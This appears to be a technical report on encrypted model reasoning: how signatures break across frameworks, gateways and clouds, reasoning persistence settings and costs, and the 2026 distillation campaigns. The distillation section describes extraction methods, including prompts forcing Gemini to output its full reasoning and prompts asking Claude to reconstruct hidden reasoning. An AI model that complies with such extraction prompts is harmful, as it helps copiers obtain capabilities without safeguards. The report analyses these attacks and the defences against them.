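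Google's version of Chat Completions carries the signature in an extra field inside the tool call. A developer had argued on OpenAI's forum that Chat Completions could carry encrypted reasoning in an optional field, and Google's version shows that it can. The drawback, as Helix's trouble shows, is that software already using the format may discard fields it doesn't recognise.

Even Google's own software may have had this problem. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer using Google's Agent Development Kit reported that the kit appeared to remove signatures when saving a conversation to a database. The agent crashed when it reloaded the history, and the error message fits the developer's diagnosis. Turning off the readable thoughts didn't help, and the developer couldn't switch to stored conversations because their chosen server location didn't support them. They asked Google to preserve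 the signature field.

Image generation caused a different failure. The developer in *400 Invalid Argument with thought_signature on text parts* stored messages in a neutral format with no provider-specific data. This worked with Gemini 3 Pro in ordinary conversations, but the image model rejected a text part that had no signature. The rejection is consistent with Basu Mallick and Schmid's announcement, but according to Google's cloud documentation, Gemini 3 Pro Image does not return this error. The rule may differ between Google's two platforms.

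These reports show what kinds of software broke, but not how many applications did. The stricter check probably helped, because developers are more likely to fix an error than a small drop in quality they can't see. But developers who relied on someone else's framework often couldn't fix the error themselves, and had to wait for an update or stop using tools with Gemini 3.

### LiteLLM sends reasoning to the wrong organisation

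A conversation can break even when the client returns every block unchanged. LiteLLM is a gateway that can spread an application's requests over several deployments, each with its own API key, to get more capacity. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 24 February 2026) describes how this broke conversations that carried OpenAI's encrypted reasoning.

OpenAI ties each encrypted item to the organisation whose key produced it. In one example, LiteLLM sent the first request to an Azure deployment in the eastern United States and received a reasoning item. LiteLLM then sent the follow-up to a deployment in western Europe that belonged to a different organisation. That deployment couldn't decrypt the item, and the request failed with the error code `invalid_encrypted_content`.

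First requests always worked, because they contained no encrypted reasoning. Follow-ups failed intermittently, and more often when there were more deployments. With random routing, half of the follow-ups would go to the wrong deployment if there were two, and three-quarters would if there were four.

LiteLLM's existing ways to keep a conversation on one deployment had drawbacks. One needed the previous response's identifier, which some clients, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, didn't send. Another sent all of a user's requests to one deployment, so the user couldn't use the capacity of the others.

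LiteLLM's fix labels the encrypted reasoning with the deployment that produced it. LiteLLM writes the label into the item's identifier and also adds it to the front of the encrypted string, because Codex doesn't always return the identifier. When the item comes back, LiteLLM reads the label, chooses the right deployment and removes the label before forwarding the request, so OpenAI receives the original string. Requests without encrypted reasoning can still go to any deployment.

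In the first version of the fix, LiteLLM labelled the complete response but not the individual streamed pieces that Codex reads, so users kept getting the error. A second fix on 3 March added the label to those pieces.

Each conversation still depends on a single deployment. Kankute and colleagues let these requests bypass LiteLLM's own rate limits because the requests would fail on any other deployment. If the right deployment is out of service, their published code falls back to the others, which can't decrypt the reasoning if they belong to another organisation.

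### Claude's signatures fail across cloud platforms

A month earlier, customers who used Claude through more than one cloud platform had a similar problem. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. On 23 January 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reported that requests were failing because of invalid signatures in thinking blocks.

The errors occurred only when an application mixed platforms, for instance by getting a response from Bedrock and sending it back through Anthropic's API. Anthropic announced at 05:09 UTC that it had identified the problem, and 13 minutes later it advised customers not to mix platforms. It had a fix in place by 07:32.

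Anthropic did not publicly explain why the signatures had stopped working across platforms. The fix didn't repair every block that customers had already stored. Anthropic warned that responses generated between midnight and 08:00 UTC could still cause errors if an application later sent them to a different platform. Applications could avoid the error by continuing these conversations on the platform where they started.

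Only some servers can read the encrypted reasoning, so moving a conversation between servers can be hard even though the requests are stateless. A developer who uses several accounts or platforms in case of outages may be able to switch only new conversations to the backup.

### What Gemini 4 and the Interactions API require

Google kept the compulsory check for Gemini 4 and now asks developers to return more signatures. It tells those moving from Gemini 3 to keep the signatures from all previous turns, on final text as well as tool calls, but still to put a signature on only the first of several parallel calls. The check appears to cover only tool calls in the current turn, so an application that drops older signatures may get no warning.

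Google's *사고 서명*, the Korean edition of its cloud guide to thought signatures, describes other ways reasoning can be lost without an error. If the application edits earlier messages, or changes the system instructions or tool descriptions partway through, the server leaves out reasoning that no longer matches. It also leaves out signatures from an incompatible model or project. A successful request therefore doesn't prove that Gemini received its earlier reasoning. A cut-off or damaged signature still causes a 400 error.

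Google's newer Interactions API, launched in beta on 11 December 2025, can handle the signatures for the developer. By default it stores the conversation and its signatures, much as OpenAI's Responses API stores reasoning items. At launch, Google kept these conversations for one day on the free tier and 55 days on the paid tier, according to Techzine's *Google Interactions API makes AI agents faster and more efficient*.

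Developers can also use the Interactions API statelessly. In this mode, reasoning arrives in separate "thought" steps, and Google requires the application to return every one unchanged, even if the developer switches to another Gemini model during the conversation. Google's server then works out whether the new model can use the reasoning. Software should be less likely to lose a separate step than a field inside a tool call, but it would still lose the step if it discards steps with no readable summary.

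In June 2026, Google made the Interactions API the default interface for Gemini. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that `generateContent` still works but won't get new features for agents.

Since 26 October 2026, Google has stored `generateContent` requests by default for new projects on the paid tier, so developers who use `generateContent` to avoid storing data with Google now have to check their settings. The storage seems to be for logging, so applications still have to return signatures themselves.

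### What an application has to store

To work safely with all three providers, an application should keep each response exactly as it arrived and send that copy back. The encrypted reasoning is in a different place for each interface:

| Interface | Where the reasoning is | How an application can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | `encrypted_content` in a reasoning item | Keeping only messages and tool calls |
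| Anthropic Messages | `signature` in a thinking block, or `data` in a redacted one | Removing blocks with no readable text |
| Google `generateContent` | `thoughtSignature` on a tool call or another part | Converting the part to a format without that field |
| Google Interactions | `signature` in a thought step | Removing steps with no summary |

The order matters as well as the contents. With `generateContent`, the application also shouldn't merge parts of a response, because the signature has to stay on its original part. When a text response arrives in pieces, the signature may come in a part with no text, so code that skips empty parts would lose it.

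The database needs room for long strings because Google sets no fixed limit on a signature's length. Google's signatures don't expire, so an application can resume a saved conversation later. The application should also store each tool call's identifier and name with the result. If those in the result don't match the call, Gemini 3 models usually return an empty response instead of an error.

The application should record which provider, model, account and cloud platform produced each response, so it can send the next request somewhere that can read the reasoning. It also needs to keep the system instructions and tool descriptions used for each response.

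To switch providers, client software needs a plain version of the conversation with just the messages, tool calls and tool results. If the new provider is Google and the turn is unfinished, the software also has to add dummy signatures.

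## Reasoning is kept from one user turn to the next (November 2025 to 2026)

Until late 2025, models usually kept their reasoning while they worked through a turn and lost it when the user sent the next message. Anthropic changed this in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which keeps the reasoning from every earlier turn in its context. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Google now asks developers using Gemini 4 to return the signatures from all previous turns.

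Suppose the user in the Paris example gets today's temperature and then asks, "What about tomorrow?" OpenAI's o3 would receive the first question, the tool call, the temperature and its own answer, but not its reasoning from that turn. GPT-5.6 would also receive that reasoning. The difference matters more for an agent that looks for a bug in one turn and fixes it in the next.

### Why the providers changed the rule

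OpenAI had told developers that o3 and o4-mini were trained to work best without earlier reasoning. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* said that reasoning tokens were discarded as a conversation continued, and asked developers to return only the reasoning produced since the last user message. OpenAI then changed the training. Its *Builders guide to GPT-5.6* says that GPT-5.6 was trained "end-to-end" with features that include reasoning that persists across turns.

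Developers therefore can't assume that an older model will improve if they give it reasoning from earlier turns, because its training may not have included such input.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives two reasons for keeping the reasoning: better answers in long conversations and more efficient caching. Anthropic also mentions caching, but on quality it claims only that keeping old reasoning has "no negative effect on model performance". Old reasoning also makes the context longer, which Anthropic says reduces accuracy. Perhaps the reasoning is useful enough to make up for the extra length, but Anthropic gives no figures that would let a developer check.

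### OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting

OpenAI lets developers choose how much old reasoning the model receives. The setting is called `reasoning.context` and has three values. If GPT-5.6 calls a weather tool to answer the question about tomorrow, these are the results when the application returns the forecast:

| Value | Reasoning the model receives |
|---|---|
| `current_turn` | Its reasoning about tomorrow only |
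| `all_turns` | Its reasoning about both days |
| `auto` | Whatever the model's default allows, which for GPT-5.6 is both days |

Omitting the setting has the same effect as `auto`. The model's context always includes the questions, tool calls, results and answers.

The setting applies to one request at a time. In an example from OpenAI, the first request asks the model to inspect a repository and identify a likely bug. The second, shortened here, asks for the fix:

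```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.1-sol",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_...",
  "input": "Now patch the bug and explain the change.",
  "reasoning": {"context": "all_turns"}
}
```

The second request can use the reasoning from the first, even though the first used `current_turn`. That setting only controls which reasoning the model receives for that one response. It doesn't delete any reasoning, so an application can leave out old reasoning for one turn and use it again in the next.

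`all_turns` works only if the server can get the earlier reasoning. An application can identify the previous response, as in the example, or attach the response to a stored conversation. If storage is off, the application has to send back the whole history, including every encrypted reasoning item. If it sends back only the visible messages, `all_turns` has no effect.

A developer can confirm which mode the model used by reading the `reasoning.context` field in the response, which contains either `current_turn` or `all_turns`. This field doesn't confirm that any particular piece of reasoning reached the model. OpenAI provides a second field, `input_transformations`, which helps developers find reasoning items that the API removed and see why it removed each one. The reason `turn_boundary` means that the item came from an earlier turn and the model was using only reasoning from the current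 turn.

Another reason, `model_mismatch`, appears when an application changes models. Reasoning can move between models only within one family, so GPT-5.6 can't use reasoning from GPT-5.5 even with `all_turns`. The API leaves out the old reasoning and still answers the request.

OpenAI is inconsistent about whether models in the same family can share reasoning. It says in one place that GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can reuse each other's reasoning, and in another that the API removes reasoning when a developer moves to a less capable model in the same family. If the second rule applies, an application that plans with Sol and then switches to the cheaper Luna loses the plan, but one that moves from Luna up to Sol keeps it. Developers who switch models to save money should check `input_transformations` before relying on either statement.

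### Which GPT-6 models support `all_turns`?

The GPT-6 models most likely all support `all_turns`, although OpenAI's reasoning guide names only one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. It lists persisted reasoning among the GPT-5.6 features that GPT-6 also supports, and makes no exception for any of the four. OpenRouter says the setting is available on "GPT-5.6 and newer", which would also include GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

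The list in the reasoning guide also seems incomplete for older models. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer sent `all_turns` to two models not on the list. The API rejected it for GPT-5.2, with an error that gave `auto` and `current_turn` as the supported values, but accepted it for GPT-5.4. The test doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 used the reasoning from earlier turns.

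The default for GPT-6 is less certain. OpenAI says that models released before GPT-5.6 use only current reasoning by default, which suggests that later models use reasoning from all turns, but it states this default only for GPT-5.6. A developer can avoid relying on the default by setting `all_turns`. A model that doesn't support the setting should return an error, as GPT-5.2 did, and a model that does will include the mode in its response.

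### Which Claude models keep their reasoning

Anthropic decides by model whether reasoning survives into the next turn:

| Model line | Keep reasoning from all turns | Keep only the current turn's |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus 4.5 and later | Earlier models |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.6 and later | Earlier models, including Sonnet 4.5 |
| Haiku | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 and earlier |
| Fable | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | None |
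| Mythos | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | None |

Models with the same version number can treat old reasoning differently. Opus 4.5 keeps it, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 do not. An application can use the same code for both kinds of model. Anthropic recommends returning every thinking block in every request, and the API removes the blocks that the model doesn't keep. The customer pays only for the blocks Claude receives.

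Developers can override the default in either direction with a context-editing option called `clear_thinking_20251015`. They might use it to free up space in a long session with Opus 5.5, or to keep more reasoning with Sonnet 4.5. The number in the name looks like a date, 15 October 2025, which would mean the option existed shortly before keeping everything became the default with Opus 4.5.

An application can also leave out old thinking blocks itself once a turn that used tools is over. Anthropic allows this as long as the application doesn't remove a block between two others it keeps. For example, it can drop the oldest reasoning and keep the newest, but it can't pick out only the most useful parts.

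Changing Claude models mid-conversation may also lose reasoning, because each model can read blocks from only some of the others. Turning thinking on or off mid-turn can lose reasoning too. When that happens, Anthropic's API disables thinking for the request without returning an error and may remove blocks that no longer fit, so Anthropic advises developers to change the setting only between turns.

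### Open-weight models make the choice visible

With models whose weights anyone can download, the application can store the reasoning as plain text and send it back without a signature. What happens to the returned reasoning still depends on the software around the model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models follow the older rule. They write their reasoning in the `analysis` channel and the finished answer in the `final` channel. OpenAI tells developers to drop all `analysis` messages when the conversation continues after a `final` message. If the model's last message was a tool call, developers should keep the reasoning written since the previous answer. Tool calls can stay in the history after the reasoning behind them is removed.

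A company that offers gpt-oss through an API can apply this rule on its server. OpenAI asks such companies to accept earlier reasoning from the application, then keep or drop it as the model's format requires. OpenAI's Chat Completions format has no field for readable reasoning, so OpenAI recommends using OpenRouter's `reasoning` field. An application can therefore send everything back, as it can with Claude, and the server can still give gpt-oss the history its format requires.

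Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own hardware could ignore the rule and leave all the reasoning in. OpenAI advises against this, so they should test whether the answers improve.

DeepSeek's current API ignores reasoning sent back to it from turns without a tool call. This rule makes sense if the model answers simple questions in full but, after a series of tool calls, leaves much of what it learned out of its answer.

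Developers can also edit and reuse readable reasoning in ways that `all_turns` doesn't allow. They can cut 3,000 tokens of reasoning down to the two sentences that matter, correct a wrong assumption, or pass the text to a different company's model. They can also run a conversation twice, with and without the old reasoning, and read the new reasoning to see whether the model used the old reasoning. With an encrypted block, developers can still compare the answers, but they have to guess why the answers differ.

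### Two tests on puzzle games

The largest published gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public set of games. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness, the program that runs it through each game. With OpenAI's own harness, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

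The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and the brief notes it had written about them, but not the plans behind them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them.

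According to OpenAI, the model spent less time thinking before each action when it kept its reasoning, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. That would explain much of the token savings. But OpenAI didn't publish a score for either change alone, so it's unclear how much of the 25-point gain came from keeping the reasoning.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that it uses one standard setup for every model, without providers' special settings, to keep the comparison fair. This is a good reason to use the standard setup for ranking models, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how well a model will work in an application that uses the special settings.

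ARC Prize later ran both kinds of test itself on GPT-6 Astra, as it describes in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The results below are from its semi-private games, at the five levels of reasoning effort that OpenAI's API accepts for this model:

| Effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| `low` | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| `medium` | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
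| `high` | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| `xhigh` | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| `max` | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

GPT-6 Astra did much better at `low` effort with its earlier reasoning kept than at `max` effort without it, and cost less. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction cut the cost at every effort level, by a third to three-fifths. On games that the model solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens in total when its reasoning was kept. Higher effort helped a lot with the standard harness, perhaps because it gave the model more room to redo its earlier reasoning.

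These results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's because ARC Prize has no obvious interest in making the model look good with OpenAI's settings. But they still combine two changes, and the scores are too close to 100% to show whether more effort helps once the model has its old reasoning.

Both tests are also hard to apply to ordinary conversations because each game is one long task with one goal. Carrying reasoning from one move to the next resembles carrying it between tool calls, and the older rule would have kept the reasoning too if the harness had treated each move as a tool call within a single turn. The tests are therefore good evidence against discarding reasoning mid-task, but weaker evidence for keeping it after the user asks for something new.

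The size of the gain probably also depends on how easily a model can recover what it has forgotten. In a game with no instructions, a model can record the rules it discovers only in its notes and reasoning, while in a software project it can reopen the files. This may partly explain why OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports only a 3% improvement on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench.

### When old reasoning might hurt

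OpenAI recommends `all_turns` when the goals, assumptions and priorities of a task stay the same, and `current_turn` when the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. This advice implies that old reasoning can interfere with later turns, but OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens or how much it matters.

A user might ask a travel agent's assistant for a hotel on a budget of $100 a night. The model spends 3,000 tokens comparing hotels and rules out everything near the centre as too expensive. The user then raises the budget to $300, but the context still contains a long argument against hotels that are now affordable. A good model should start the comparison again, though a less careful one might keep to its old shortlist, and the user could not see why.

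Even irrelevant reasoning slightly lowers quality if it fills the context. OpenAI says that working with a fuller context window can slightly impair performance, and gave this as one of its arguments for compaction.

Developers could measure this risk fairly easily by taking real conversations in which the user changed their mind, running the last turn several times with each setting, and comparing the answers. This would measure the risk better than either test on ARC-AGI-3, where the goal of each game stays the same.

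### What it costs to keep the reasoning

Keeping reasoning adds to the input of every later request. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, and in each one the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token visible answer. The second request includes one earlier response, the third includes two, and so on up to nine in the tenth, so the application sends earlier responses 45 times in total.

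If the model loses its reasoning after each turn, the resent output totals 45 × 500 = 22,500 tokens. If it keeps the reasoning, the total is 45 × 3,500 = 157,500 tokens, seven times as many. OpenAI bills for the same tokens even if it stores the conversation.

The increase in price is smaller. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. Writing input to the cache costs $2.50 per million, and reading it from the cache costs $0.10. If caching works perfectly, the application pays to write each response to the cache once and then reads it cheaply in every later turn. The costs for the ten turns are as follows, leaving out the user's messages and the developer's instructions:

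| | Without old reasoning | With old reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses | $0.350 | $0.350 |
| Resending them, no caching | $0.045 | $0.315 |
| Resending them, full caching | $0.013 | $0.091 |
| Total, no caching | $0.395 | $0.665 |
| Total, full caching | $0.363 | $0.441 |

Keeping the reasoning therefore adds 68% to the bill without caching, but only about 22% with it.

The table assumes that the model reasons just as much whether or not its earlier reasoning is kept, but it should reason less in later turns if it can build on what it has already worked out. Keeping the reasoning breaks even if the model writes about 23% less reasoning from the second turn on with full caching, or about 56% less without caching. (Both figures account for shorter reasoning also being cheaper to resend.) The savings on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a 23% reduction is realistic for a long task with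 a single goal, but it is less likely in a conversation that moves between unrelated questions.

Tool calls can reverse the comparison. Suppose the model reasons for 3,000 tokens and then calls a tool that returns a 20,000-token document. If the server drops the reasoning at the start of the next turn, this breaks the cache, and the application has to pay to write the document to the cache again, which costs 5 cents at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. If the server keeps the reasoning, reading both the reasoning and the document from the cache costs less than a quarter of a cent. The old reasoning adds only 0.03 cents to each later turn, so it would take more than 150 turns to use up the saving.

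For the same reason, switching between `all_turns` and `current_turn` could be expensive in a conversation with large tool results.

These savings depend on the user replying before the cache expires. OpenAI tells developers moving from older models to set the cache lifetime to 30 minutes. Since October, developers have also been able to pay for a 12-hour cache, but writing to it costs 2.5 times the normal input price. If a user returns to a conversation the next day, the developer pays for the whole history again, including all the reasoning.

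Keeping reasoning also makes very long conversations reach length limits sooner. GPT-6.1 Sol's listed prices apply only to prompts of up to 272,000 tokens. In this example, the model's output would pass that limit at the 79th turn with reasoning included, but only after more than 500 turns without it. Anthropic tells developers whose models keep all their reasoning to plan for it like any other part of the conversation, and to clear old thinking if they need the space.

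An agent that works on one problem for many turns, uses tools heavily and gets quick replies should normally keep its reasoning. A help desk that answers a series of separate questions benefits less and could use `current_turn` from the start. Customers that delete encrypted blocks after each turn, as a hospital could with o3, may get a worse next answer from GPT-5.6.

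## Distillation campaigns and the test of whether hiding helps (2025 to 2026)

When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one factor but gave no evidence that anyone would copy the text. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described organised attempts to copy their models. OpenAI had always hidden its commercial models' reasoning, and the other two had switched to summaries nine months earlier, so these accounts also give some idea of how well hiding works.

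### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns to copy another, called the teacher. Anthropic's example of Claude finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 shows why the teacher's reasoning is useful. A student that sees only the answer, 21, can learn only the result for that pair. The reasoning shows each division and remainder, so the student can learn steps that work for any pair. On harder problems, the reasoning also shows how the teacher notices and corrects mistakes.

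DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025, with the small models it released alongside R1. It trained them on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of which included reasoning. One of them, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

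Later that month, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in the s1 experiment that a student could learn from far fewer examples. They chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and collected reasoning and answers from a Gemini model that still returned its reasoning. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more correct answer out of 30 than training on 1,000.

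Models have long since passed these scores, but the experiment still shows how few reasoning examples a copier may need. The Qwen model had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the 1,000 examples probably taught it to use what it knew. Teaching a model a skill it lacks may take many more.

Neither experiment shows what a student learns from answers alone. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, cite earlier work in which students learned substantially more from reasoning than from answers. In their own test, a small Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training only on R1's answers. They suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned the model for that benchmark, so training on answers may do less harm in other tests.

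Having the teacher's reasoning probably helps less for coding and tool use, because a finished program shows how the problem was solved and a sequence of tool calls shows the teacher's steps in order.

### What the companies reported in February 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on China. The company accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). It also said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a think-tank summary of the memo, says these methods included third-party routers and unauthorised resellers.

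Google Threat Intelligence Group published its account the same day in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini output its full reasoning in the language of the user's question. Google thought the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said it had spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, but did not say whether any had leaked first.

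Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world without naming any of them. In April, Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that all the major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies. The sources cited for this include Google's report, which doesn't support the claim about Google.

Anthropic gave the most detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

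| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision; later, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek, the company that politicians mention most, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. To get around the hidden reasoning, some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic found its campaign. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

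Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. A single prompt asking for a careful data analysis would look innocent, so Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of similar prompts, spread over hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill.

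Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The report describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic couldn't precisely quantify what the companies gained from copying, though its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

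### Denials, warnings and threats of sanctions

DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer questions about OpenAI's memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. None of the three companies in Anthropic's report had replied to Fox News when it published its story. Moonshot has since denied that it develops its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

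The US government took up the accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns. Kratsios argued that copied products could appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions "will be on the table" for covert campaigns that amount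 to intellectual property theft.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had originally named. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

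Parts of the advisory are hard to believe as written. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out five weeks after R1. DeepSeek updated R1 later in 2025, which could explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not GPT-5. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model and read its reasoning. These mistakes don't disprove the campaigns, which the companies had reported separately, but they are a reason to be careful with the advisory's lists of which model trained which.

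### Lost investment and missing safeguards

Providers have a commercial argument against distillation. Anthropic says a competitor can get powerful capabilities from another company's model in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Klein told Fox News that reinforcement learning was increasingly important for staying ahead, and that distillation lets a competitor extract the results of that training. The competitor avoids paying for both the training and the experiments that failed. If copying is cheap and quick enough, companies have less reason to do the expensive work first.

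The safety argument is that copying may transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If a copier asks only for help with code, Claude has little reason to refuse, so the student model's training data contains few refusals. OpenAI's memo made a similar point about biology and chemistry. Anthropic adds that if the copier then releases the student's weights, nobody can withdraw the model.

Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, a model by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government centre assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits. Anthropic says Zhipu developed it by extracting cyber capabilities from leading American models. The assessment supports the concern about dangerous open models but doesn't establish how much of GLM-5.3's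 ability came from copying.

A distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe, because the company that copies it can add its own safeguards. A model developed independently may also lack them. The safety argument for hiding reasoning therefore depends on whether copying gives less careful developers dangerous abilities sooner than they could have developed them alone. That is plausible, especially for a company short of computing power. The argument is stronger for hiding Claude's reasoning about cyberattacks than for hiding its reasoning about which restaurant to choose.

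### Competition and honest research

Critics can point out that the same measures protect the providers' revenue by limiting who can build a competing product. The providers also supply most of the evidence that the measures are necessary. OpenAI's agreement generally prohibits customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, but Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

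A broad ban on distillation could prohibit a lot of ordinary work. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which hundreds of companies signed on 24 July, describes distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models. The signatories accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but ask for targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of "sweeping restrictions". They include OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, though Anthropic's February report also calls distillation a legitimate method.

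Critics also doubt that copying matters as much as the agencies claim. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a little data from the best model can greatly improve a skill for which a developer has no training process of its own, but that most distillation is the rather benign work of cleaning and refining existing data. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the original.

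If Zhang is right, copying is a poor way to become the leader, but it can still hurt the company being copied, because customers may choose a model that is nearly as good and costs much less.

Some of the defences burden honest researchers. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. A university group studying how models reason may also need thousands of similar prompts, so its traffic could look much like that of someone copying the model.

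### How much does hiding keep from a copier?

Hiding the reasoning can't protect data in the visible response. When DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, it wanted the grades, which it could use as rewards in its own training. Copiers also had Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, which are just as useful without the reasoning. MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the reported exchanges, targeted coding and tool use. According to the September advisory, MiniMax distilled reasoning as well, but much of what it wanted would have been in the code and tool calls.

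Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records that describe a similar practice. Researchers used American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies built software to automate the process. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

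Hiding reasoning gives more protection to skills that depend on a lot of it, such as difficult mathematics, because a copier must do without the reasoning or find a replacement. DeepSeek got a replacement by prompting Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response. The result was not Claude's original reasoning and might leave out false starts, but a student model could still learn the method from it. Anthropic now refuses such requests on several newer models.

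Zhang and colleagues found in March 2026 that answers and summaries alone can be enough to improve another model's reasoning substantially, so a provider that keeps its model's full reasoning hidden still reveals something useful for distillation.

Hiding reasoning has one clear advantage over banning accounts. Martindale notes that providers struggle to stop copiers from buying other people's conversations with a model. The original customer may have broken no rule that Anthropic's systems could detect, and the copier never contacts Anthropic. But if the model's reasoning was hidden, the copier can read at most a summary of it.

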